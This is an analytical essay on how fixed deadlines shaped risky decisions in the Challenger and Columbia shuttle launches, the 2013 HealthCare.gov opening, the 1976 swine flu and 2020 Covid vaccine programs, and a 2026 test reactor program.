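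So Vaughan's account best explains why the shuttle was still flying with those joints in 1986, while pressure best explains why Thiokol withdrew its advice against launching after little more than two hours. The two explanations overlap, because Vaughan traced the habit partly to hard goals and scarce resources. Thiokol was also under commercial pressure to please its customer, which might have had the same effect without a crowded launch schedule.

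Jones objects that both explanations put too much weight on the last people who could have prevented the accident. The shuttle had no escape system for its crew, who sat beside the fuel tank rather than above it. If the chance of losing a shuttle was about 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 135 flights was 1 − 0.99¹³⁵, or 74%. An accident at some point was therefore likely even with patient managers. That does not excuse the January 28 launch, which was much riskier than an average flight and which NASA could have postponed until a warmer day.

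### Columbia and February 19, 2004

Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003. During its launch on January 16, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and knocked a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during the return. The flight was a science mission that did not visit the International Space Station, but a deadline for the station had affected how managers treated an earlier loss of foam.

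That deadline was February 19, 2004, the launch date for Node 2, a connecting module that would complete the core of the American part of the station. The station had run far over budget. According to the investigators, the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation". NASA had to show that it could keep to a schedule and a budget, or construction might stop at that core, far short of what the agency wanted. Its new leaders saw an on-time launch as proof that their approach was working, and doubts about the date "were brushed aside", according to the investigators' report (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2003). NASA headquarters distributed a computer screensaver that counted down to the day. The pressure that the investigators described came from the threat to the station's budget, although the date also fell in an election year.

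Foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight in 1981, although the design rules allowed no significant debris. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how managers came to treat the damage as a repair job between flights instead of a danger to the crew. Vaughan testified before the board, and the history of the foam closely resembles what she had described.

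On October 7, 2002, a piece of foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the tank of the shuttle Atlantis and dented one of its boosters. It came from the bipod ramp, a thick block of foam near the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. When NASA noticed foam missing from this spot on earlier flights, it declared an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that someone had to resolve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. This time the photographic experts recommended the same label, but the program's managers refused it. They asked instead for a study due on December 5, although the next shuttle was to launch on November 10. They later moved the due date until after Columbia's planned return, so two crews would fly before anyone reported on the cause.

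The reasons given at the review for the November flight were poor. One slide included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office put the chance of avoiding another loss of foam from the ramp at 99%. The board later counted 7 such losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. At that rate, the chance of at least one loss in the next two flights was 19%. NASA had missed two of the seven at the time, but its estimate also left out three that it knew about.

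The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the Node 2 date "appears to have influenced" the managers' decision. If the November flight had slipped past early December, the crew on the station would have exceeded their 180-day limit in orbit and NASA would have missed the Node 2 date. The board also found that the schedule had no slack left, and that the four flights planned for the last five months would have required an effort like the one just before the Challenger accident.

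The timing supports the board's view. Two decades of habit can explain why managers were relaxed about foam, but not why they departed from their own procedure in October 2002, when following it might have delayed the next flight. Still, classifying the foam loss as an anomaly might not have saved Columbia. Managers had closed earlier anomalies with weak arguments, and in 1992 they had launched a shuttle with an anomaly still open.

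Engineers noticed the foam strike on Columbia's second day in orbit and wanted better pictures of the wing, but managers declined to request them. The board found that the managers were worried about how the strike might affect the launch schedule, though they also sincerely believed that foam could not seriously harm a shuttle. In 1988, after debris hit Atlantis, mission control had told the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. Columbia carried no arm on its last flight, so outside pictures mattered more. The Space Review argues that the crew could not have been saved even if the damage had been known. The board was less certain, and worked out plans for a rescue by a second shuttle and for a repair in orbit, either of which might have brought them home.

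### How a date biases a decision

In both cases the engineers had reason to worry but no proof. When commissioners asked Boisjoly about the cold, he said he had been unable to quantify his concern. In October 2002, nobody knew why the foam was coming off. When evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case, and a crowded schedule tends to put that burden on the people who want to wait. A delay means a certain loss of time, which managers can count in days, while flying carries a small chance of disaster that looks smaller after each safe landing.

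Managers can be biased in this way without knowing it, which is one reason the board wanted technical experts outside the shuttle program to control its safety requirements. NASA behaved differently when it had a written limit. On January 27, the crosswinds exceeded the limit, so managers called off the launch, and nobody had to prove that the wind would cause a crash. NASA had no such limit for the temperature of the joints, and that night Mulloy used the lack of one as an argument for launching.

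## HealthCare.gov and its fixed opening date in 2013

HealthCare.gov is the website where people in most American states can compare and buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, which President Barack Obama signed on March 23, 2010. It opened on October 1, 2013, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The shuttle's managers could postpone a launch, and often did, but some of the people who built HealthCare.gov wrongly thought that the law fixed their opening date.

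### Where October 1 came from

In the Affordable Care Act, Congress required every state to have an insurance exchange, a marketplace where people could compare plans and apply for subsidies, by January 1, 2014. It left the opening day to the secretary of health and human services, who had until July 1, 2012 to choose the dates of the first enrollment period, according to the U.S. Code. The department's regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, set the period from October 1, 2013 to March 31, 2014.

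People who wanted coverage from January 1 originally had to pick a plan by December 15, so an October 1 opening gave them 75 days. The site had to open some weeks before the new year, but the act did not require it to open on October 1.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) built the site. CMS is the agency in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) that runs the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. It first planned to launch on July 1, 2013, but in mid-2012 it moved the date to October 1, according to a case study by the HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the department's watchdog. The office's staff interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents for the study. Several key technical staff told them that they had never discussed the date with the agency's leaders, either when officials chose it or later.

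Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary, could probably have moved the opening date again by amending the regulation, although opponents might have argued in court that the Affordable Care Act required a final decision by July 2012. The administration was willing to change other parts of the timetable. The Congressional Research Service (2017) describes a series of delays and other changes that the administration announced before and during the first enrollment period. The larger obstacle to moving the opening date was political, because the White House had publicly committed itself to October 1.

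### How the time ran out

CMS and its parent department had three and a half years from the signing of the act to the opening, but they used up much of that time before the programmers knew what to build.

| Event | Time left before opening |
|---|---|
| Obama signs the act (March 2010) | 42 months |
| CMS hires the main software contractor (September 2011) | 24 months |
| The Supreme Court upholds the requirement to buy insurance (June 2012) | 15 months |
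| Final deadline for states to submit plans for their own exchanges (December 2012) | 9½ months |
| CMS finalizes the application form (April 2013) | 5 months |
| CMS more than doubles its own technical staff on the project (August 2013) | 1–2 months |
| A test shows that the site can hold far fewer users than planned (September 26) | 5 days |

The act required a simpler website, which only described insurance plans, by July 1, 2010. A small team built it in three months for about $17 million, and it worked. Department staff later said this success may have led them to underestimate the full site, which had to verify identities, check incomes against tax records, calculate subsidies and send enrollments to insurers.

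HHS first made a new office responsible for the exchanges, and that office concentrated on writing regulations. In January 2011 HHS moved the work to CMS, which put the policy staff and the technical staff in separate divisions. Nobody below the head of CMS was in charge of the whole project. When investigators asked which division had led it, staff named four different ones.

CMS hired CGI Federal to build the core of the site, and Quality Software Services (QSSI) to build the connection to other agencies' records and, later, the system for creating accounts. Four of the 16 eligible companies bid for the core contract, and CMS found only CGI's proposal technically acceptable. Doubts about whether the law would survive may have discouraged other companies from bidding.

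The contractors did not know how many states they were building for. Under the U.S. Code's *State flexibility in operation and enforcement of Exchanges and related requirements*, HHS had to run an exchange in any state that would not have its own ready. In 2010, officials mostly expected states to want their own exchanges and thought that as few as eight might use the federal one. But some states judged the job too hard, and others did not want to help carry out the law. HHS postponed the states' deadline several times, and in the end 36 states used HealthCare.gov. The site needed much the same functions however many states used it, but each additional state increased the computing capacity required.

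Late rules made it harder for states to choose. One governor complained to Sebelius in October 2012 that he had too little information to decide. Press reports after the launch claimed that the White House had held back some rules until after the November 2012 presidential election to keep them out of the campaign. The timing is consistent with that claim, since the states' final deadline fell five weeks after the vote and CMS settled the benefits that plans must cover only in February 2013. But the HHS Office of Inspector General also records causes of delay unrelated to the election. A contractor recalled that regulations "slowed to a trickle" while officials waited for the Supreme Court, and CMS rewrote policies when states objected to them. The election may have delayed the project, but nobody has shown by how much.

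Each late policy decision changed the instructions to the programmers. CGI worked in short cycles, often two weeks long, and each was supposed to end with a small piece of working, testable software. CMS often changed its requirements in the middle of a cycle. For example, it decided late whether one member of a family or all of them had to prove their identity. CMS staff without the authority to change CGI's contract also added work to it, which led to a $28 million overrun. From February 2012, CGI warned in its weekly reports that late decisions were delaying the software, but the changes continued into 2013.

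### Cutting features and tests

In May 2013, CMS asked CGI for a fairly simple component that would let people create accounts before enrollment began. It was due on July 1. A week later, CMS staff found 105 defects in it. For many of the staff, this was the first tangible sign of how far behind the project was.

CMS then added 60 of its own staff to the 51 already on the project, though some thought it was too late for newcomers to learn the system, as Brooks's law would predict. From mid-August, it also held meetings to decide what the site could launch without.

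| Feature | Planned | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-language site | October 1, 2013 | Early December 2013 |
| Browsing plans without a full application | October 1, 2013 | Limited version later in October 2013 |
| Website for small businesses | October 1, 2013 | November 2014 |
| Automated payments to insurers | First enrollment period | Still unfinished in early 2016 |

These cuts came too late to save much work. For example, CMS decided to drop the browsing tool only 11 days before the opening, after tests showed that it gave inaccurate information.

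The fixed opening date hurt testing most. By August, CMS and its contractors knew they would not finish checking whether each function worked. They never completed end-to-end testing, in which testers follow imaginary customers through the whole system, because the pieces arrived too late to test together. One contractor called skipping such a test "suicide". The CMS technical team considered an on-time launch more important and planned to fix problems afterwards. In 2014, CMS stopped nearly all changes to the code on October 7, which left 39 days for end-to-end tests before enrollment opened on November 15.

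### Eighteen warnings

CMS received 18 formal, detailed warnings about the project between July 2011 and July 2013. The warnings failed partly because CMS split them between technical staff and senior officials. TurningPoint Global Solutions wrote 11 scathing technical reports, which CMS showed only to technical staff. One from April 2013 listed poor capacity planning among the ten biggest risks. Early in 2013, Sebelius hired the consultants McKinsey to review how CMS was managing the project. McKinsey's recommendations went only to senior officials, and the official who led the technical work said that the technical staff did not know the recommendations existed.

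The most common advice was to put one person in charge and stop revising policy. In early 2013, CMS assigned its chief operating officer to lead the project. But it didn't formally announce the appointment, and the new leader kept a demanding existing job while the deputy post was vacant.

GAO's public warning of June 19, *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2013), noted that CMS would run exchanges in 34 states and that CMS's tasks there might still change. Nextgov's *GAO warns CMS exchanges behind schedule* (2013) reported that testing delays had left little margin for error. But in a passage quoted by HealthLeaders Media, GAO said that the deadlines missed so far might not matter, and that whether the exchanges would open smoothly in October "cannot yet be determined". An official who wanted to go ahead could find support in that cautious wording. HHS responded that it was confident,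 according to PLANSPONSOR's *HHS Expresses Confidence Exchanges Will Be Ready* (2013).

During the summer, the technical staff reported less to their superiors. They were busy, and most thought they would succeed in the end, so they saw little point in causing alarm. When the agency's leaders asked for a live demonstration in August, CGI showed them still pictures of the screens. It gave two successful live demonstrations in September, which probably reassured the leaders more than the pictures had worried them.

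The last formal check was on security. Federal guidelines require a senior official to accept the risks of a computer system in writing before it goes into use. On September 24, CMS's chief information security officer objected that testing of the core system was incomplete. The authorization was formally a decision about whether to launch, but the only open question was who would take responsibility. CMS officials decided that someone more senior than usual should sign, and on September 27 the head of CMS authorized the system for six months, on condition that the agency finish the tests in that time. The agency ran more tests in December and gave full approval the following March.

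No leader at CMS seriously discussed a delay. Some staff feared that a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CGI did not ask for more time because it assumed that the White House would refuse. Others may have expected somebody to postpone the launch at the last minute, as CMS had done in 2005, when it opened the website for a new Medicare drug benefit three weeks late. That program had recovered from a bad start, so the trouble in 2013 looked normal to people who had worked on both.

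### Opening day

About 250,000 people were on the site at once on October 1, five times as many as CMS had planned for. Outages began within two hours. The US government's chief technology officer publicly blamed the volume of visitors, but the site had other faults. In some cases the software sent more than 100 requests to its database for an operation that needed one or two.

Congress had also failed to fund the government, which shut down that morning and stayed closed for 16 days. During the shutdown, the offices that worked on the exchange had about a third of their usual staff.

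The first obstacle for visitors was the system for creating accounts. QSSI, which had built it, said it had expected many people to look at plans without an account, and blamed some of the excess traffic on the decision to drop the browsing tool. CMS replied that the tool would have required an account anyway. Whichever was right, an end-to-end test would probably have exposed the misunderstanding before the site opened. The account system's failure also hid worse faults in later parts of the site, because programmers had to go through the same system to reach them.

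### The repair

Three weeks after the opening, HHS put Jeffrey Zients, a former White House budget official, in charge of the repair. The White House recruited a small group of engineers from leading technology firms. The engineers chose to fix the existing code because building a new site would have taken too long.

Most of their other changes were to the way people worked:

- Staff from CMS and the contractors moved into one command center and took tasks according to skill, whoever employed them.
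- QSSI became the systems integrator, the company that coordinates all the technical work. Advisers had suggested such a role well before the launch, but CMS thought it was already filling it.
- CMS bought tools to monitor the site. Until then, one of the engineers recalled, the team often learned of an outage from CNN.
- A board that approved changes to the software, and had often cancelled its meetings before the launch, now met every day.
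- Separate teams began to build replacements for the weakest parts in case the repairs failed.

The site was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. On December 1 it could hold over 35,000 users at once. That was about a seventh of the crowd on opening day, so CMS added a "waiting room", which held visitors back when the site was full and offered to email them when there was space. CMS also gave people nine more days to sign up for coverage starting January 1.

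About 1.2 million people had chosen a plan through HealthCare.gov by December 28, and 5.4 million by the end of the first enrollment period, which met the agency's main goals. Some of the website's back-end systems were still missing. In February 2014, CMS had not resolved 2.6 million of the 2.9 million cases in which an applicant's details did not match government records.

The estimated value of the six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million. CGI's share rose from $58 million to $207 million, partly because CMS had agreed to pay all of CGI's costs, including the cost of fixing CGI's own defects. According to GAO, CMS withheld only about $267,000, or 2%, of CGI's fee. In January 2014, CMS hired Accenture to take over the work.

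### What a later date would have changed

The HHS Office of Inspector General called the lack of clear leadership the most critical failure, though it also listed the fixed deadline among the reasons the project was so risky. GAO's *Healthcare.gov* (2014) likewise found that CMS had worked without effective planning or oversight. On this view, the deadline only exposed faults that would have surfaced anyway.

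The program's other fixed dates support that view. The 2010 team met the legal deadline for the first, simpler website. In October 2013, HHS promised, without consulting the leaders at the command center, that the site would work for most users by the end of November, and the repair team met that deadline. The second enrollment period opened on November 15, 2014 with no system outages. CMS had cut about half of the features on its managers' list seven months before the opening, and it adapted the old account system when a new one was not ready by late summer.

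These comparisons are a little unfair to the managers of 2013. The 2010 website did not sell insurance, the November promise was loosely worded, and the 2014 team started with a working site and mostly settled policies. But the comparisons show that CMS could meet a fixed date when the task was small enough and someone was clearly in charge.

A short postponement would probably not have been enough. Even with better leaders and outside engineers, the repair took until December 1. If CMS had opened the site then, people would have had about three weeks to sign up for January coverage, and that includes the extended deadline. The engineers and new leaders came because the site had failed in public, so a quiet delay under the old managers might not have brought them.

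Poor management caused most of HealthCare.gov's defects, but CMS opened the site before anyone had tested it as a whole mainly because its managers believed the October 1 date could not move. CMS had shown it could delay a launch when it postponed the Medicare drug website, which was not ready. In 2013 its managers treated delay as impossible, so they could do little in response to a warning except work harder.

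CMS also had options between opening fully on October 1 and not opening at all. It could have made its cuts in the spring, when they would have freed months of work time. It could have opened with the waiting room it added in the autumn, which would have kept the opening-day crowd from overwhelming the site, though most people would still have waited a long time. It could also have let people browse plans without an account, as it did later that October, and taken applications by telephone and on paper while the online form was unfinished.

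Opening the site to a few states at a time would have exposed thousands of people to its faults instead of millions. It would probably have required amending the regulation, which had every exchange start enrollment on the same day. One HHS official later called it "a crazy idea" to launch to 300 million Americans on day one. CMS staged the release of a new application form in 2014, giving it in September to the relatively few people who could enroll outside the normal period and in November to all new customers.

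## Vaccine programs in two election years, 1976 and 2020

In 1976 and 2020, the US government tried to vaccinate most of the country against a new virus while the president was campaigning to stay in office. Officials could have rewritten the regulation that set HealthCare.gov's opening date, but they could not control the timing of an epidemic. Both vaccine programs therefore had good reason to hurry regardless of the elections, which makes the elections' effect harder to see.

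### Swine flu at Fort Dix

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began to get respiratory infections. One of them refused to go to the hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On February 12, the Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine flu in four of the recruits, including the one who died.

The virus resembled the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies to it, and it had apparently passed from person to person. Blood tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 recruits (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*), or perhaps as many as 500 (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978, *The Swine Flu Affair*). But doctors had confirmed only 13 cases of illness, and searches elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army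 camps and abroad found no further spread.

CDC's outside advisers on vaccines met on March 10. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not say so at the meeting. A repeat of 1918 was much less likely, because the virus would have to both spread widely and be unusually deadly. If each had an independent 2% chance, the chance of both would be 1 in 2,500. On March 15, David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the White House budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

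### One deadline for two decisions

Officials were in a hurry in March 1976 because manufacturers, who grew flu vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs, had just finished the batch for the next winter. Manufacturers normally slaughtered the roosters at that point, and then could not have resumed production for several months. David Sencer, the director of CDC, told his superiors on March 13 that they had about two weeks to decide.

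That deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, wanted to make it and store it, and he asked what evidence would justify using it. He got no answer. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile because a flu shot takes two weeks to protect anyone, and by then the virus could have spread through a city and travelers could have carried it by plane to others. Sencer's memo combined making the vaccine and giving it to everyone into a single choice, "go or no go". Paul O'Neill, the deputy budget director, recalled that the White House saw no reason to "decide twice".

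The staff had a point about speed, but nobody had to decide in March whether to vaccinate in the fall. In a letter that spring, Alexander suggested preparing everything but holding off on vaccination if no more outbreaks had appeared by September, after the southern hemisphere's winter.

President Gerald Ford reviewed the plan on March 22 and asked to hear from scientists before he decided. Two days later he met a group that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival developers of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. No one spoke when he asked for objections, although one expert later regretted keeping quiet. Ford then walked to the press room and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

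### The election or the flu season?

Ford had called the meeting with the scientists before the primary loss that makes his timing look suspicious. He unexpectedly lost North Carolina to Ronald Reagan, his rival for the Republican nomination, on March 23, the day before his announcement. The time allowed by the egg supply was running out anyway. His advisers also saw little to gain. One told him that voters would have sore arms in October if there was no pandemic, and that nothing he had done would be enough if there was one. An NBC reporter looked for an enthusiast among Ford's political advisers and did not find one.

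Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that party politics did not drive the program. They wrote their review for Joseph Califano, the health secretary under Jimmy Carter, who had beaten Ford, so they had no obvious reason to protect Ford. They relied heavily on participants' memories, but the dates support their conclusion, because the schedule followed the flu season and the availability of eggs for making the vaccine.

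Voters influenced the decision in another way. Mathews later said that after a pandemic "you can't face the electorate" and explain that you thought a 2% or 5% risk was too small to act on. One participant called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head" because it would leak if Ford turned it down. Politicians might reason like this in any year, but the blame would come sooner in an election year.

The election also hurt the program once Ford had publicly backed it. Sources inside CDC told CBS reporters that mass vaccination was unjustified, and some of the reporters decided that the motive must be political. Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the program at CDC, later called Ford's televised role a mistake because they thought a presidential initiative is harder to change or stop. In their closing chapter, *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg treat it as obvious, needing no argument, that Ford should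 not have been "out front".

### Ten weeks of vaccination

The plan was to begin delivering about 200 million doses in June, start vaccinating in July and finish before winter. The day after Ford's announcement, Maurice Hilleman, who led virus research at the manufacturer Merck, warned that this could not be done by the fall because each egg would probably yield one dose instead of two. A week later, the government's top health official told Congress that he was aiming to vaccinate 95% of Americans.

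Vaccination started on October 1, about three months behind schedule. Field trials had shown that one dose did not work in children, so researchers had to run a second trial. The manufacturers had also refused to release the vaccine until the government took on the risk of lawsuits. The program's managers accepted the delay and kept the trials, which were the largest held for a flu vaccine up to then.

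Health workers vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks, more than twice the previous record for a flu season. Then the CDC's monitoring detected cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes weakness and sometimes paralysis or death. The usual estimate, which *Vaccine Hesitancy* repeats, is one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 extra cases in total.

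This was a small risk for each person. In an ordinary year, between 0.4 and 4 people in every 100,000 develop the syndrome, according to *Lighting Strikes Twice*, so the shot added about as much risk as a person normally runs in three months to two and a half years. Almost anyone would have accepted that during a pandemic. But there was no pandemic, so the vaccine had no benefit to justify the risk, and officials suspended the program on December 16. Mass vaccination never resumed, though Califano allowed limited use for people at high risk the following February. He also dismissed Sencer.

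CDC deserves credit for finding the problem. It had set up the monitoring before the first injection, and Michael Hattwick, who led that work, had expected some nerve complications. But nobody had worked out how many cases would be too many if the pandemic did not arrive, or answered Alexander's question about when to start vaccinating.

### How Operation Warp Speed saved time

The Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to develop, make and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. The health and defense departments ran the program together. Its goal was to have 300 million doses by January 2021, although earlier vaccines had usually taken many years.

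A company normally develops a vaccine one step at a time. It tests for safety in a few dozen people, then in hundreds, then runs a phase 3 trial, in which tens of thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo. It prepares for mass production only when success looks likely. This order limits how much money the company loses if the vaccine fails, as most do, but it doesn't make the tests any better. Warp Speed paid companies to prepare factories and make doses while the trials were still running.

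Suppose a phase 3 trial takes 6 months, and preparing the factories and making the first doses takes 5. Doing one after the other takes 11 months, while doing both at once takes only as long as the slower one, 6 months, without shortening the trial. But if the vaccine fails, the money spent on manufacturing is lost. If the government spends $1 billion on doses of a vaccine with an even chance of success, it loses $500 million on average, which is a lot for a company but very little compared with the cost of a pandemic.

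The government also backed six vaccines of three different types, in case some failed. It promised up to $1.2 billion for AstraZeneca's vaccine, which US regulators never authorized. It agreed to pay Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorized them. Pfizer paid for its own development and took the risk of making doses before authorization.

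The phase 3 trials stayed large, with 43,538 people enrolled in Pfizer's. The trials produced results quickly partly because the virus was so widespread that enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccine worked. The number of doses fell short, and the companies had released only about 64 million by the end of January 2021.

Warp Speed also separated the decision to buy a vaccine from the decision to use it, which Sencer had combined. The government bought the vaccine first and waited for the trial results before deciding whether to use it.

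### Pressure for a vaccine before November 3

The decision belonged to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which could grant an emergency use authorization, allowing a product to be used before full approval. President Trump wanted one before the election on November 3. He told supporters that a vaccine might come "before a special date" and added that they knew which date he meant. His chief of staff, Mark Meadows, asked FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to shorten the timeline as much as possible. These details come from a 2022 report by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority. The panel had a strong incentive to make Trump look bad, but it relied on text messages, emails and an interview with Hahn, whom Trump had appointed.

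The agency had already shown that it could yield to political pressure. On August 23, the day before the Republican convention, it authorized convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients, after Trump accused it of stalling. Hahn told reporters that the treatment would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. That grossly overstated the benefit shown in the data, and he apologized the next day.

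In September 2020, nine vaccine companies publicly pledged to ask for authorization only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The pledge did not specify how long a company had to watch its volunteers for side effects.

Over the summer, FDA had decided to ask for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, which meant that at least half of the vaccinated volunteers had to have reached the two-month mark. Krause and Gruber (2020), two of the agency's senior vaccine scientists, explained the choice in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects that a vaccine plausibly causes generally begin within six weeks, and two months leaves time to notice and examine them. It is also long enough to show whether protection fades almost immediately. For full approval, FDA usually wants six months of safety data.

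*Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) reports that Peter Marks, the head of FDA's vaccine division, named Guillain-Barré syndrome among the conditions the rule should catch. But about 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial, so at the 1976 rate of one extra case in 100,000, the chance of even one extra case among them was about 20%. Marks acknowledged that the rule was imperfect and said that monitoring would continue after any authorization.

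Pfizer also could not have met the two-month requirement by the election on November 3. Half its volunteers would have needed their second dose by September 3 and, because the doses were three weeks apart, their first by about August 13. The trial had begun only in late July, and TribLive reported that the company expected to reach 30,000 volunteers in the third week of September.

When FDA sent its draft guidance for review that month, officials in the health secretary's office and the White House, including Meadows, questioned the two months of follow-up. On September 23 Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it. Hahn refused to change it, arguing that reporters would find out about any change and the public would then trust the vaccines less.

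On October 6 the agency got around the White House by putting its advice to the companies, including the two months, in an appendix to briefing papers that it had to publish for a meeting of its outside advisers. Hahn told the White House that the papers were coming but did not ask permission. Meadows called later that day to say that the formal guidance now had approval, and FDA released it within hours. Trump called it "another political hit job". Two administration officials told New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) that nobody had blocked the guidance and that it had simply gone through review, but Trump's public remarks make that hard to believe.

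### The timing of Pfizer's results

Pfizer had planned to first look at its results when 32 volunteers had caught Covid-19. If the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size, a vaccine's efficacy is 1 − v/p, where v is the number of cases in the vaccine group and p the number in the placebo group. The efficacy required for success was higher at an early look because chance affects small numbers more. The Pulitzer Center gives the requirement as 76.9% at 32 cases and 58.8% at 120. At most 6 of the 32 cases could therefore be in the vaccine group, since 1 − 6/26 = 76.9%.

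The early look could have produced a result before the election, and it was controversial among medical experts (Fortune, 2020). After talking to the FDA, the companies dropped it and agreed to wait for at least 62 cases. They had 94 when they analyzed the data on November 8. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced the next day, six days after the election, that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. Trump accused Pfizer of holding the news back.

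The accusation has persisted, and Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* (2025) describes an inquiry by Republicans in Congress into Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer scientist. A later employer reported that he had said the timing "wasn't a coincidence". Dormitzer denied any delay and said that he and his colleagues had done everything they could to reach FDA as early as possible. The committee later subpoenaed him. There is some reason for suspicion, because a Pfizer executive told the news site STAT in November 2020 that the company's laboratory had stopped testing samples in late October, during the talks with FDA, and had started again the day after the election. Changing the plan before anyone knew the results was sound statistical practice and would have required some such pause, but the pause would also have suited anyone who wanted to keep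 the news out of the campaign.

Even if somebody did delay the results, this hardly delayed the vaccine. The companies announced that they would reach the two-month safety mark in the third week of November, and they applied on November 20. A result in October would have changed the headlines before the vote, but the FDA's rule would still have kept the vaccine from the public.

FDA's outside advisers reviewed the application in an open meeting on December 10, and that evening Hahn told Meadows that the agency would go ahead. The next morning Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines "NOW", and according to press reports Meadows threatened Hahn's job. FDA issued the authorization that day, 38 days after the election. The threats could have sped it up by hours at most, because the scientists had already decided.

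### Why the two-month rule held

The White House could withhold the document, but the companies already knew what was in it. FDA had told them over the summer, while they were designing their trials, that it would expect two months of follow-up. Once the briefing papers were also public, anyone could check an application against the rule, and a weaker standard would have looked like a favor to the president. There had been no such rule for convalescent plasma, although FDA could also accept more doubt about a treatment for very ill patients than about a vaccine for healthy people.

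Career staff had chosen the period for medical reasons and were willing to defend it publicly. Ten days after the guidance came out, Krause and Gruber wrote that a shorter period "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorization. Hahn was a political appointee, and his behavior over plasma suggests that he might have given in without the career staff. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that he told the House panel he objected to changes because his scientists had written the guidance.

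The outside advisers gave FDA a reason, independent of the White House, to publish the rule, and made the rule harder to weaken. At their meeting on October 22, they broadly agreed that the agency should not accept less than two months of follow-up, according to slides by FDA (2020). Some thought two months was too short, and the World Health Organization had proposed three.

The companies may have mattered most, because regulators can't authorize a vaccine until a company submits it. The companies wanted to sell to billions of healthy people, many of whom suspected that politicians were rushing the science. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, said that he could not imagine a company challenging the agency's role. Unlike the contractors on the shuttle and HealthCare.gov, a vaccine company had to persuade the public as well as satisfy the government.

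Whether two months was the right length is harder to judge. Pfizer applied 11 days after announcing its results, and the wait might have been closer to a month if it had kept the early look. Covid-19 was killing more than a thousand Americans a day. But doses were scarce at first, so an earlier start would have protected relatively few people, and a serious side effect or a public scandal could have deterred many more from getting vaccinated. The rule was also somewhat flexible. Marks said that a median of seven weeks would not be a problem, according to Mezher (2020), *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*.

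India came closer to timing a vaccine's release to a national holiday. On July 2, 2020, the head of its medical research council wrote to hospitals that a vaccine called Covaxin should be ready for public use by August 15, Independence Day. Nobody had yet tested it on people. Indian scientists protested that the schedule was impossible, and the council replied that it had only meant to cut red tape. On August 15, the vaccine was still in early trials. The government authorized it for restricted use on January 3, 2021, before the phase 3 trial had produced any efficacy results. When vaccinations began two weeks later, doctors at a large public hospital in Delhi asked for a different vaccine. The completed trial found that Covaxin's efficacy was about 78%.

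## Three reactors by July 4, 2026

India missed its Independence Day deadline for Covaxin, but American companies met a similar deadline for nuclear reactors. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order in which he told the energy secretary to approve at least three test reactors. The goal was to make each one critical, meaning that its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by July 4, 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence. Three reactors became critical by June 30, and a fourth followed 20 minutes into July 4.

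### A date chosen for effect

The order left 407 days to approve, build and start the reactors. For test reactors on the Energy Department's own sites, the same order allowed up to two years after a company submitted a largely complete application. In NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024, said that research reactors typically take at least two years from the start of construction. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, an essay sympathetic to the program, describes the choice of July 4 as "certainly for effect". The Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone to ramp up nuclear* (2026) reports that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, admitted in August 2025 that the goal might be too ambitious, though he still thought it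 achievable.

If the companies had missed the deadline, the administration would have been embarrassed but little else would have happened, because nobody was waiting to buy power from these reactors. HealthCare.gov was different because millions of people needed it to work when it opened.

### The Energy Department as regulator

A company that wants to run a commercial reactor in the United States needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress set up the NRC as an independent agency in 1975, partly because its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Energy Department kept the right to regulate its own reactors, a handful on government land. Trump's order extended that exception by classing advanced reactors as research if the department had enough control over them and they sold no power, which let private companies build them without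 an NRC license.

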